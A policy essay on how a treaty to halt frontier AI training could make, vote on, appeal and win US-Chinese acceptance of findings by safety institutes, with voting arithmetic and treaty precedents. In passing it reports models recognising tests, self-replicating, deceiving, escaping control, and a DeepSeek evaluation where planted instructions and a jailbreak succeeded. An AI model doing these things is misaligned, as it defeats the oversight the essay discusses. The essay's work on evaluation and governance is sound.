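Iran's first case took 37 months from the report to a penalty. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double about ten times in that period, or grow roughly a thousandfold, though the trend may well not last that long. Even the 13 weeks between the report on Ltamenah and the Executive Council's decision would be nearly enough for one doubling. Nuclear diplomacy could tolerate some delay because Iran needed years to build and run thousands of centrifuges. If a halt treaty sent every finding through a similar series of meetings, a stronger model would probably have replaced the one under review before the meetings produced a decision.

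### How far the comparison holds

The IAEA and the OPCW have mostly judged past events, such as whether Iran had declared its uranium and whether Syria had used sarin. An AI authority would have to judge how likely something was to happen in the coming months, often before any model had broken a rule. Governments have disputed physical evidence such as soil samples, and they would find it much easier to dispute a forecast.

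Part of the June 2025 resolution is closer to what an AI authority would need. The Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, not that Iran was building a bomb. A halt treaty could use similar wording and require a halt once examiners could no longer confirm that people could control the most advanced models. Examiners can establish that they are unable to confirm control more easily than they can predict an escape, and a company would have to answer with evidence instead of just criticising the forecast.

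But such a trigger might require a halt immediately. The UK institute's directors already doubted, in their letter to the prime minister, that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Governments that wanted a conditional treaty would have to limit the trigger to models already in training or use. They would also have to specify what evidence examiners need to confirm that people are in control, just as the IAEA specifies how often to check each kind of material.

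A halt would also bind every party at once. The 23 governments that voted to report Iran in 2026 did not have to close anything at home, whereas a government voting for a halt might be shutting down its most valuable companies. We should therefore expect governments to be much more reluctant than the Board has been. But a general halt would not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Iran can complain that the Board let South Korea off, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons. A halt that applied the same rule to every frontier laboratory would avoid such complaints, though its costs would still fall mainly on the United States and China.

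Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has much experience of ruling against a great power, and the governments found in breach have been much weaker than their main accusers. When someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but its members never formally found Russia in breach. The main parties to a halt treaty would all be countries that inspectors have usually treated with care.

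Those countries would also pay for the authority. In 2002 the United States, which supplied more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to remove its first head, José Bustani, for alleged mismanagement. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstaining. Bustani blamed the dismissal on his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have meant chemical inspections there and could have complicated the American case for war. In July 2003, four months after the invasion of Iraq, an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. If a large contributor could have the OPCW's head removed over possible inspections in another country, the head of an AI authority would have reason to fear dismissal for halting that contributor's own companies.

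Automatic activation would avoid some of these problems, because governments would accept the consequences before they knew whom a finding would hurt. The sanctions of September 2025 returned automatically, and no veto could stop them, but Russia and China treated them as void. If the United States or China treated an automatic halt as void, its companies could keep training while the other country had to decide whether to keep observing the halt.

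## Voting rules, vetoes and appeals

Governments will fight over who can make, block or overturn a finding that activates a halt automatically. If activation takes a vote, they will also fight over the voting rule. Scholefield and colleagues' draft provisions have no rule for combining the results of several institutes, even though the same three test results can lead to a halt under one rule and to more training under another.

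### Three institutes and three rules

Suppose three institutes test the same model. As in the earlier example, each catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one institute's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Suppose three institutes test each model independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one alarm is enough for a halt, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so they catch 99.2% of dangerous models. But a safe model avoids a halt only when all three clear it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%), so 27.1% of safe models cause a false alarm. If all three must agree, false alarms fall to 0.1% of safe models, but the institutes catch only 51.2% of dangerous ones. If at least two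 must agree, they catch 89.6%, which is the 51.2% chance that all three raise the alarm plus a 38.4% chance that exactly two do.

| Alarms needed | Dangers caught | False alarms | Dangers caught if one institute always votes no | False alarms if one institute always votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 27.1% | 96% | 19% |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% | 64% | 1% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

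A two-out-of-three rule misses fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than relying on a single institute. If 5% of models are dangerous, an alarm under this rule is correct about 63% of the time, compared with 30% for a single institute, so it would meet even a "more likely than not" standard. A unanimity rule misses almost half of the dangerous models even when every institute reports honestly.

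The last two columns assume that one government has told its institute never to raise an alarm. Under unanimity, this prevents any halt. Under a two-out-of-three rule, detection falls to 64%, which is worse than one honest institute would achieve alone. A government far behind in AI might instead have its institute raise an alarm every time. If one alarm were enough, this would always trigger a halt. Under a two-out-of-three rule, it would raise the false alarm rate to 19%.

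Negotiators might want to exclude the institute of the developer's own country. This helps only if they also lower the number of alarms needed to trigger a halt. With two institutes left, requiring alarms from both still catches only 64% of dangers. Accepting an alarm from either catches 96%, but with a 19% false alarm rate. The excluded institute may also be the only one cleared to run the most sensitive tests.

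### When the institutes make the same mistake

The argument for majority voting goes back to the 18th-century Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and they vote independently, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), correlated errors can erode or even reverse this advantage.

The institutes' errors would probably be correlated. In the network's joint exercises, a few members built the tools that everyone's results depended on. A model that recognises a shared test in London will probably also recognise it in Tokyo and Washington. Suppose a shared test gives all three institutes the same result half the time, and their results are otherwise independent. A two-out-of-three vote would then catch 84.8% of dangers instead of 89.6%, and false alarms would rise from 2.8% to 6.4%. If the institutes always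 got the same result, every voting rule would perform the same as a single institute.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth. For *n* voters whose votes have a correlation of *γ*, the number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *γ*)

In the example, the correlation is 0.5, so three institutes count as only one and a half independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as only about ten. Adding institutes to the network would therefore do little good if they all used the same methods. It could even do harm if a shared blind spot made each institute more likely to be wrong than right, because a majority vote among more institutes would then be more likely to be wrong.

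*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this effect in nine AI models that acted as judges. Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Institutes also use AI models to read test transcripts, so if three institutes use similar models, all three could overlook the same attempt at sabotage.

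Variety among the voting institutes helps more than a larger number of them. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 finding that a majority can become more accurate when different groups tend to err in opposite directions, even if some voters are poorly informed. A treaty could require each institute to design and run its own test in addition to the common one. The results would be harder to compare, but agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

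### How existing treaties count votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

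The nuclear test-ban treaty instead puts the burden on governments that want an inspection. According to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an inspection within 96 hours, so a government can help block one by staying away from the vote. Neither treaty lets the accusing or the accused government vote.

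The World Trade Organization's dispute rules, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, favour the finding most strongly. Only a unanimous vote can reject a panel's report, so even the winning side would have to vote to reject it. The UN Security Council is at the other extreme, because a decision on anything but procedure needs nine of 15 votes and the agreement of the five permanent members, according to the United Nations' *Voting System* page.

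Some of these rules would have changed the outcome of the IAEA Board's vote on Iran in June 2025. The 35-member Board adopted the finding by 19 votes to 3. The finding would have survived under the trade rule and under the chemical weapons rule, which would have required 27 votes to stop it. It would have failed under the test-ban rule, which requires 21 votes in favour in a body of that size, and under the Security Council's rule, because Russia and China were among the three opponents.

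A rule that favours action has no effect unless someone starts the process. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, presumably in part because accusing another state harms relations with it. In a halt treaty, the institutes' report should start the process, so that no government has to make an accusation.

### A veto for the United States and China

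The simplest rule would require both leading AI powers to consent to a halt, as in the text by Scher and colleagues. Training would continue until both agreed, so delay favours whichever government least wants to stop. That will often be the leader, but a country close behind may also want a few more months to catch up before a halt fixes their relative positions.

If one government vetoed a halt, the other could still halt alone, but not for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The United States would then have to choose between resuming training and losing its lead.

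Drafters could soften the veto by letting a member block a decision only by voting against it, not by abstaining. The Security Council works this way in practice. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* notes that the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 with one permanent member voting in favour and four abstaining. A president who could not publicly support halting American companies might still abstain.

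A veto can also work in favour of a halt if governments have to approve training rather than a stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips with built-in rules that would expire unless a set of approvers renewed them. Any approver whose consent was essential could then stop the whole industry. The paper suggests this might be desirable, because AI development could endanger all of humanity and would then need the consent of every major stakeholder. Chips that run existing AI services could follow separate rules, so that a dispute between governments over research would not shut down a hospital's software.

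Delay would then favour anyone who wanted AI development to stop, including a country that had fallen behind and hoped to hold back its rivals. The paper also considers letting fewer than all the approvers change the rules. A government that disliked the new rules could leave its chips on stricter fallback rules, which would not allow frontier research. But the paper expects major states to find it unacceptable to give up such research indefinitely. The same objection applies to any treaty that lets one rival withhold permission for as long as it likes.

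### A double majority

A double majority requires enough votes in each of two groups, so neither group can impose a decision on the other. Under the Montreal Protocol, if the parties can't reach consensus on tightening its limits, they can still do so with the votes of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.

For a halt, one group could contain all the parties and the other only those with frontier laboratories. Countries without laboratories would have a real say but could not impose a halt on their own. But if the second group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both, so each has a veto again. If votes depend on computing power, the United States can block a halt alone because it has most of it. Adding Britain, France or the European Union would avoid a formal veto, but the United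 States and one ally could then outvote China, which would discourage China from joining.

Delay would favour the undecided members of the smaller group, because both sides would have something to offer them. A government might withhold its vote until it got access to chips or a trade concession. This bargaining may be acceptable if the decision takes a week, but not if it takes six months.

### A short halt that lapses

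An automatic thirty-day halt could continue unless governments voted to end it, but governments may more readily accept a halt that lapses unless they vote to confirm it. Both give testers time to examine the model and other institutes time to repeat their tests.

A month-long halt becomes expensive if it is easy to trigger. Suppose the three institutes test 20 frontier models a year, 19 of them safe, and one alarm stops the whole industry for thirty days. About five false alarms a year would then stop companies for roughly five months of every year. Requiring two alarms would reduce this to about one false halt every two years. The treaty could therefore let a single alarm pause the model concerned and require two for a general halt.

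If a halt lapses after a month unless governments vote to extend it, opponents can end it by delaying the vote. If it continues until governments vote to end it, supporters can prolong it by blocking that vote, including any that mainly want to freeze a rival's progress. The test-ban treaty combines both approaches. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes. The inspectors must submit a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it. This seems sound, since members should need less persuading once inspectors have found something worth pursuing.

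If negotiators insist that a provisional halt lapse unless it is confirmed, they could at least count a missing vote as a vote to confirm. An opponent would then have to vote against the halt by name, after reading the evidence. They should also forbid anyone from using the same evidence to start a second provisional halt, or an institute could renew the first one indefinitely. The test-ban treaty lets its council penalise a state for frivolous or abusive inspection requests by making it pay the costs, or by suspending its right to make requests or to sit on the council. A halt treaty should reserve such penalties for bad faith, because an institute that fears punishment for an honest mistake will wait too long to trigger a halt.

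### Appeals

The World Trade Organization shows how a right of appeal can turn into a veto, even under strict rules. Only the parties to a dispute may appeal, and only on points of law. Three of the Appellate Body's seven judges hear each case, and the rules normally allow them 60 days and never more than 90. But an appeal suspends the panel's ruling, and a single WTO member can block the appointment of new judges. If too few judges remain to hear the appeal, the ruling stays suspended.

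On 30 January 2026 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that some American tax credits for clean energy broke trade rules. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges, and so sent the ruling "into a legal void" (Naidu, 2026, *Into the Void*). In the same week the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 24 November it had done so 102 times, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American government says that the judges had exceeded their powers by inventing new obligations. While the seats are empty, a losing party can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing against it.

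The organisation's lower panels still work because nobody can leave them empty. If the parties cannot agree on panel members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General, who must appoint them within ten days. A halt treaty should fill vacancies among its appeal judges in the same way.

Under MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* draft, governments may appeal to the Director or the Executive Council if the agency takes too long to approve a training run, but they have no specific appeal against a pause. They could use the general dispute procedure, which eventually leads to the Executive Council, but the Council would then be reviewing its own agency's work. The test-ban treaty allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree, so the side that benefits from the existing situation can block this.

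The government whose companies have to stop is the obvious party to appeal, but governments that think the institutes wrongly cleared a model should have the same right. If only those harmed by a halt can appeal, judges will correct mistaken halts but never review a decision to wrongly clear a model.

Judges could sensibly decide whether testers examined the right model, followed the agreed method and had no conflict of interest, but not whether the risk was 8% or 12%, since they would know less about it than the testers. If a company says that its model only appeared to copy itself because of a setup error, the quickest remedy is for another institute to repeat the test. Limiting appeals to procedure would also make them faster, and they would need to take much less than the 90 days that the trade rules allow.

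The most important choice is probably whether the halt continues during an appeal. If an appeal suspends the halt, every company will appeal, however weak its case, because it can keep training until the court rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about inspections, which go ahead while its Executive Council deliberates. If the halt stays in force, the company will want a quick ruling but the deciding authority will have little reason to hurry, so the judges need a deadline. If they miss it, the halt should stand and substitute judges should take over the case, because if the halt ended automatically, a government could free its companies from it by keeping judges from sitting.

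### Deciding that the danger has passed

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a halt. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none sets criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave early.

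Finke graded seven kinds of condition for relaxing a limit on AI training. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is a poor indicator of whether the danger has passed. An absence of AI incidents is somewhat more informative, but someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause an incident deliberately. Only progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, got a high grade for accuracy, but it is harder to verify. Companies would also put great effort into meeting the letter of any such condition.

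In one example from the paper, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the original test its condition for lifting a halt, training would have resumed even though the safeguard could be broken.

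A council of experts could judge the evidence as a whole, but Finke expects governments to resist being bound by the council's judgment. Governments may be more or less cautious than the experts, or care more about unemployment than about AI escaping control. Finke therefore proposes a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. The parties would have to agree to those conditions. If they did not, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

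This division of labour suits a halt treaty fairly well, since experts would write the conditions and governments would accept or reject them. The deadline is less suitable because extending the limit requires agreement. A deadlock would presumably end the limit, so a government that wanted to resume training would only have to keep disagreeing. A conditional treaty could avoid this by settling the conditions before any halt begins, when no government knows whose companies will be waiting to restart.

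Somebody must still decide whether a model meets the conditions, so the arithmetic of the three institutes applies again. If all three must clear a model before its training resumes, only 0.8% of dangerous models get through, but 27.1% of safe ones stay halted, and a single institute can prolong the halt indefinitely by always refusing. If two clearances are enough, 10.4% of dangerous models get through and only 2.8% of safe ones stay halted. The treaty might reasonably use the stricter rule for the first models to restart, and exclude from the vote any institute that refuses without giving evidence.

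Governments could then have a limited power to object. Under the test-ban treaty, the inspectors' recommendation to end an inspection takes effect unless two-thirds of all council members vote against it within 72 hours. A similar rule for a halt would stop a country that was behind in AI from prolonging the halt alone. It would also make it very hard to overrule testers who had given in to industry pressure, so negotiators might let a minority of members demand a second examination.

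A government can also end the halt for itself by leaving the treaty. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It* draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke's rule would let any party escape a halt by waiting four months. MIRI's rule would prevent this if followed, but a government determined to resume training would be unlikely to give up its chips first.

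## Whether China would accept the finding

Voting rules are useful only if the voting governments trust the tests behind a finding. Most of the leading AI developers outside the United States are Chinese. If China rejected a finding, those companies would keep training models, and the United States would have little reason to stop.

### China's own bodies

In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris AI summit and called it China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad. They found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and it did not test models. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but outsiders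 could not tell which ministry backed it.

Several of its members do test models. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, identified two of them as promising partners for foreign institutes on evaluations: CAICT, a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese evaluations range from testing whether a model harms China's national image to testing whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes unclear. Foreign readers could also misunderstand a Chinese report that calls a model safe, because "safe" may partly mean that the model avoids forbidden political topics.

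The association's best-known figures are well connected. President Xi Jinping wrote a public letter praising Andrew Yao, the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They can probably get a warning to the country's leaders, but they have no power to stop a company's training run.

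Chinese institutions have written about loss of control in some detail. In 2024 the national standards committee TC260 published a governance framework that lists the risk of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. A 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, sets "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning. When the laboratory applied the framework to models that July, none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception. A halt treaty could use the same two levels, with inspections when a model crosses a yellow line and a halt when one crosses a red line.

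None of this requires Chinese developers to stop. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. The English version of the association's launch document proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese version proposes early warnings but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters little in a document with no legal force, but a halt treaty would have to contain a threshold.

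### China and the network

China is still not a member of the network, and no Chinese institution is listed as a participant in the three joint tests. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, China's role in such work "remained uncertain" in early 2025.

Some members deal with Chinese bodies separately. Singapore has worked on red-teaming with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the association's founders, and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations. In July 2026 the association held a closed workshop in Shanghai, attended by conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, among others. Participants discussed mutual recognition of standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*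 (2026). Yao told them that safety could not come from isolation and called for "reproducible evaluations that build trust". Calling for such evaluations is not the same as joining a test, but it suggests what kind of evidence Chinese scientists would find persuasive.

### Why Beijing would distrust a finding

The US institute was the network's first chair, and most of the other members are American allies. China had no part in writing the network's test methods. If the network's ten institutes announced that training had to stop, Chinese officials could reasonably see the finding as a judgment by the United States and its allies.

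Chinese officials would have further reason to suspect the US institute itself. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. BAAI is on the list. The department that limits China's access to advanced chips would therefore also employ the testers who said that AI had become too dangerous to train, and Chinese officials could easily see a halt as another export control. The United States tightened its chip limits again shortly before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

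The institute's published work on Chinese models would not help persuade China to accept its finding. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that agents built on the company's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the release to announce that American AI dominated. Budd's June 2026 letter described this research as a way for businesses to avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed in July.

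The measurements may well be right, and anyone can check them, because DeepSeek lets people download its models. But the Commerce Department presented the results as part of a commercial contest, and a halt would require Chinese officials to see the same testers as impartial. A Chinese institute also cannot test the best American models in the same way, because they are not available for download. It cannot even buy ordinary customer access in China, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there.

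US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on both AI policy and economic relations with China, said in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that China was willing to talk about AI only because the United States was in the lead. The Chinese news site Guancha carried the remarks under a headline accusing him of talking nonsense (Guancha's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026)).

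According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. If each side thinks the other entered the talks out of weakness, each may also suspect that the other wants a halt for the same reason.

### Washington's doubts about Chinese findings

American officials would have similar worries about a finding from Beijing. The association's members are mostly state-backed institutions, and Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, also works for the military industry. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so American companies would expect anything they showed a Chinese examiner to reach the security services.

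Chinese laboratories are also hard for outsiders to inspect. Foreigners can test the models that Chinese companies release, often more thoroughly than they can test American ones, but not the models still in training. No outside evaluator has published anything from inside a Chinese laboratory comparable to METR's work at Anthropic. Wagman argues that evaluators who work inside a company can solve the problem within that laboratory but not between rivals, since neither government can tell whether the other's companies have kept working in secret. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would settle for making cheating likely enough to be caught, and damaging enough to the cheater, that complying is the better choice.

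American accusations that Chinese companies have stolen AI technology add to the difficulty, as Lim and Kok (2026) note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A tester who draws out everything a model can do also learns something about how to build one, so both governments would be more reluctant to allow a more thorough joint examination.

### Signs of common ground

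Chinese scientists have repeatedly joined in warnings about loss of control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel of the first *International AI Safety Report*, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. Yao is a main organiser of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, they went further and called for an international body to ensure that countries adopt minimum safety measures, including "tripwires" similar to the triggers of a halt treaty.

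The signatories spoke only for themselves, but China's leaders have also taken up the subject. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed that session, warned three months later that self-improving AI could escape control. Singer and colleagues nevertheless considered safety a minority concern in Chinese policy circles, which focus on growth, and thought Beijing backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

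The two governments began to talk officially in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said he and President Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi came to Washington in September and called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

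The September visit produced the most useful text so far. Both governments published a commitment to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by or in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two passages side by side. They match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still refers to AI.

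The channel had no published design, and a week later the United States was still preparing to propose a notification system (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). In mid-November no public document specified who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be a natural first step towards a shared finding, but China's public summary did not mention it.

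Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither side explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). During the same visit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

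By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but had not agreed to stop anything. Trade negotiators coordinate the talks on both sides, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicts that the dialogue will lean towards export controls as a result. Trade teams meet often, which is useful in an emergency. But negotiators used to exchanging concessions might accept a safety finding only in return for chips.

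### Four ways to reach a shared finding

A treaty could try to make a finding acceptable to both countries in at least four ways, which differ in how much each side has to show the other. Those that require more disclosure are generally easier to obstruct.

| Design | What each side reveals | How a government could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel findings by each side's institute | Its conclusion and little else | Order its own institute to stay silent |
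| Tests each side repeats on its own models | Test methods and scores | Test a weaker model than its best |
| Joint technical panel | Test records and probably some company secrets | Keep experts out or refuse to agree |
| UN or neutral host | Whatever evidence the host holds | Reject the host or stop sending evidence |

**Parallel findings** are the simplest arrangement. The US institute would report on American models and a Chinese institute on Chinese ones, and neither would enter the other's laboratories. Alarms reported this way can remain credible even if a government suppresses some of them. In the earlier worked case, an alarm from a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones raised the chance of danger from 5% to about 30%. Suppose a government suppresses half of its institute's alarms about its own companies, without knowing which ones are correct.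 Outsiders would then receive alarms for 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. The ratio is still eight to one, so an alarm that gets out still raises the chance of danger to about 30%.

Pressure weakens a clean report much more. A clean report from an honest institute lowers the estimated risk from 5% to 1.2%, but one from the institute under pressure lowers it only to 3.2%, because many of that institute's clean reports hide an alarm. Alarms about a rival's models are even less informative. If an institute invented an alarm half of the times its tests found nothing, its warnings would raise the estimated risk only from 5% to about 8%.

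If a country reports that one of its own models is dangerous, the other could believe the report without much trust, as long as making it hurts the reporting country. The exception is a country so far behind that it would welcome a general halt and might give up one of its own models to get one. A treaty could deal with this by pausing only the reported model until the other country had confirmed the danger. Both institutes could file sealed findings on the same day, so that neither government could wait to see what the other reports.

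**Tests that each side can repeat** would make clean reports more believable, and they are closest to what Yao asked for. Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent. In 1988, after years of arguing about whose methods were accurate, American and Soviet scientists each used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two treaties limiting the size of nuclear tests came into force two years later.

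For AI, both institutes could first run the same test on a model that anyone can download. If the model's true success rate is 20% and each institute runs 100 trials, their scores will usually fall within about 11 percentage points of each other. A larger gap would suggest that their methods differed, and they could resolve the difference before any company's future depended on the result. Each would then test its own country's unreleased models. To stop developers from training on the questions, a program could generate new tasks from a random number that both sides helped produce, so that neither could choose easy ones.

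A self-replication study from December 2024 gives some idea of how one country's researchers might respond to another's finding. Researchers at Fudan University reported that a model from Meta and one from Alibaba had copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. Both models were freely available, so Western researchers could check the result themselves. They objected instead that copying files within a prepared computer is much easier than escaping from one. The disagreement was useful because it concerned what a test should measure rather than the testers' nationality.

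Repeatable tests cannot prove that a country tested its best model, so inspectors would also need records of how the country had used its chips.

**A joint technical panel** would have Chinese and American experts examine the evidence together. The panel would learn the most, so it would also worry security officials the most. Either government could block it by refusing visas, and it would need the same exception from American export law as treaty examiners. Some of the most suitable Chinese experts might not take part because BAAI is on the Entity List. If a finding needed a majority of each side's members, either delegation could also block the finding, as it could under a double-majority rule with only two groups.

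Scientists have agreed under such conditions before, although governments then undid much of the benefit. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed in less than two months on a system to detect secret nuclear tests, with 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. A few months later, the United States presented new data indicating that underground explosions were harder to identify than the panel had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected a trick and refused to reopen the report. The new data may have been sound, but the panel had no agreed way to revise its conclusions. An AI panel would face new evidence every few weeks, so its members would need a fixed schedule for revising their tests. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a think tank in Washington, suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A panel that wrote tests but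 did not examine companies' models would fit this suggestion and could start soon.

**A UN or neutral host** appeals more to Beijing. China has traditionally preferred the UN, and the association's launch document puts the UN at the centre of discussions about AI risk. Washington would probably refuse because Trump opposes global regulation. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Concordia AI noted that its details and timetable were still vague after the July 2025 announcement. China could probably attract many members from poorer countries, but American officials would be no more willing to accept a finding from Shanghai than Chinese officials are to accept one from a network that first met in San Francisco. Two rival bodies could also reach different findings about the same model, and each government could choose the one it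 preferred.

Singapore looks more promising as a host. It belongs to the network, has led joint tests and has worked with BAAI. It could hold the sealed findings, generate the random numbers and run the shared test on public models, but it could not force either country to submit an unreleased model. Both countries would also worry about spies getting into Singapore's computers, so it should store as little as possible.

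Combining the first two designs seems the most realistic option. If one side raised an alarm about its own models, the other would act on it, but each would accept the other's clean reports only after repeatable tests. A joint panel would keep those tests up to date. China would not have to join the network, and neither side would have to hand over a model. The arrangement would still miss a secret project that neither institute knew about.

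### What would count as acceptance

Summit statements are poor evidence that either the United States or China would accept a finding, since leaders can endorse human control without giving anything up. A single definition of a reportable incident, published in English and Chinese, would be better evidence. Without one, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche has warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an early opportunity to publish one.

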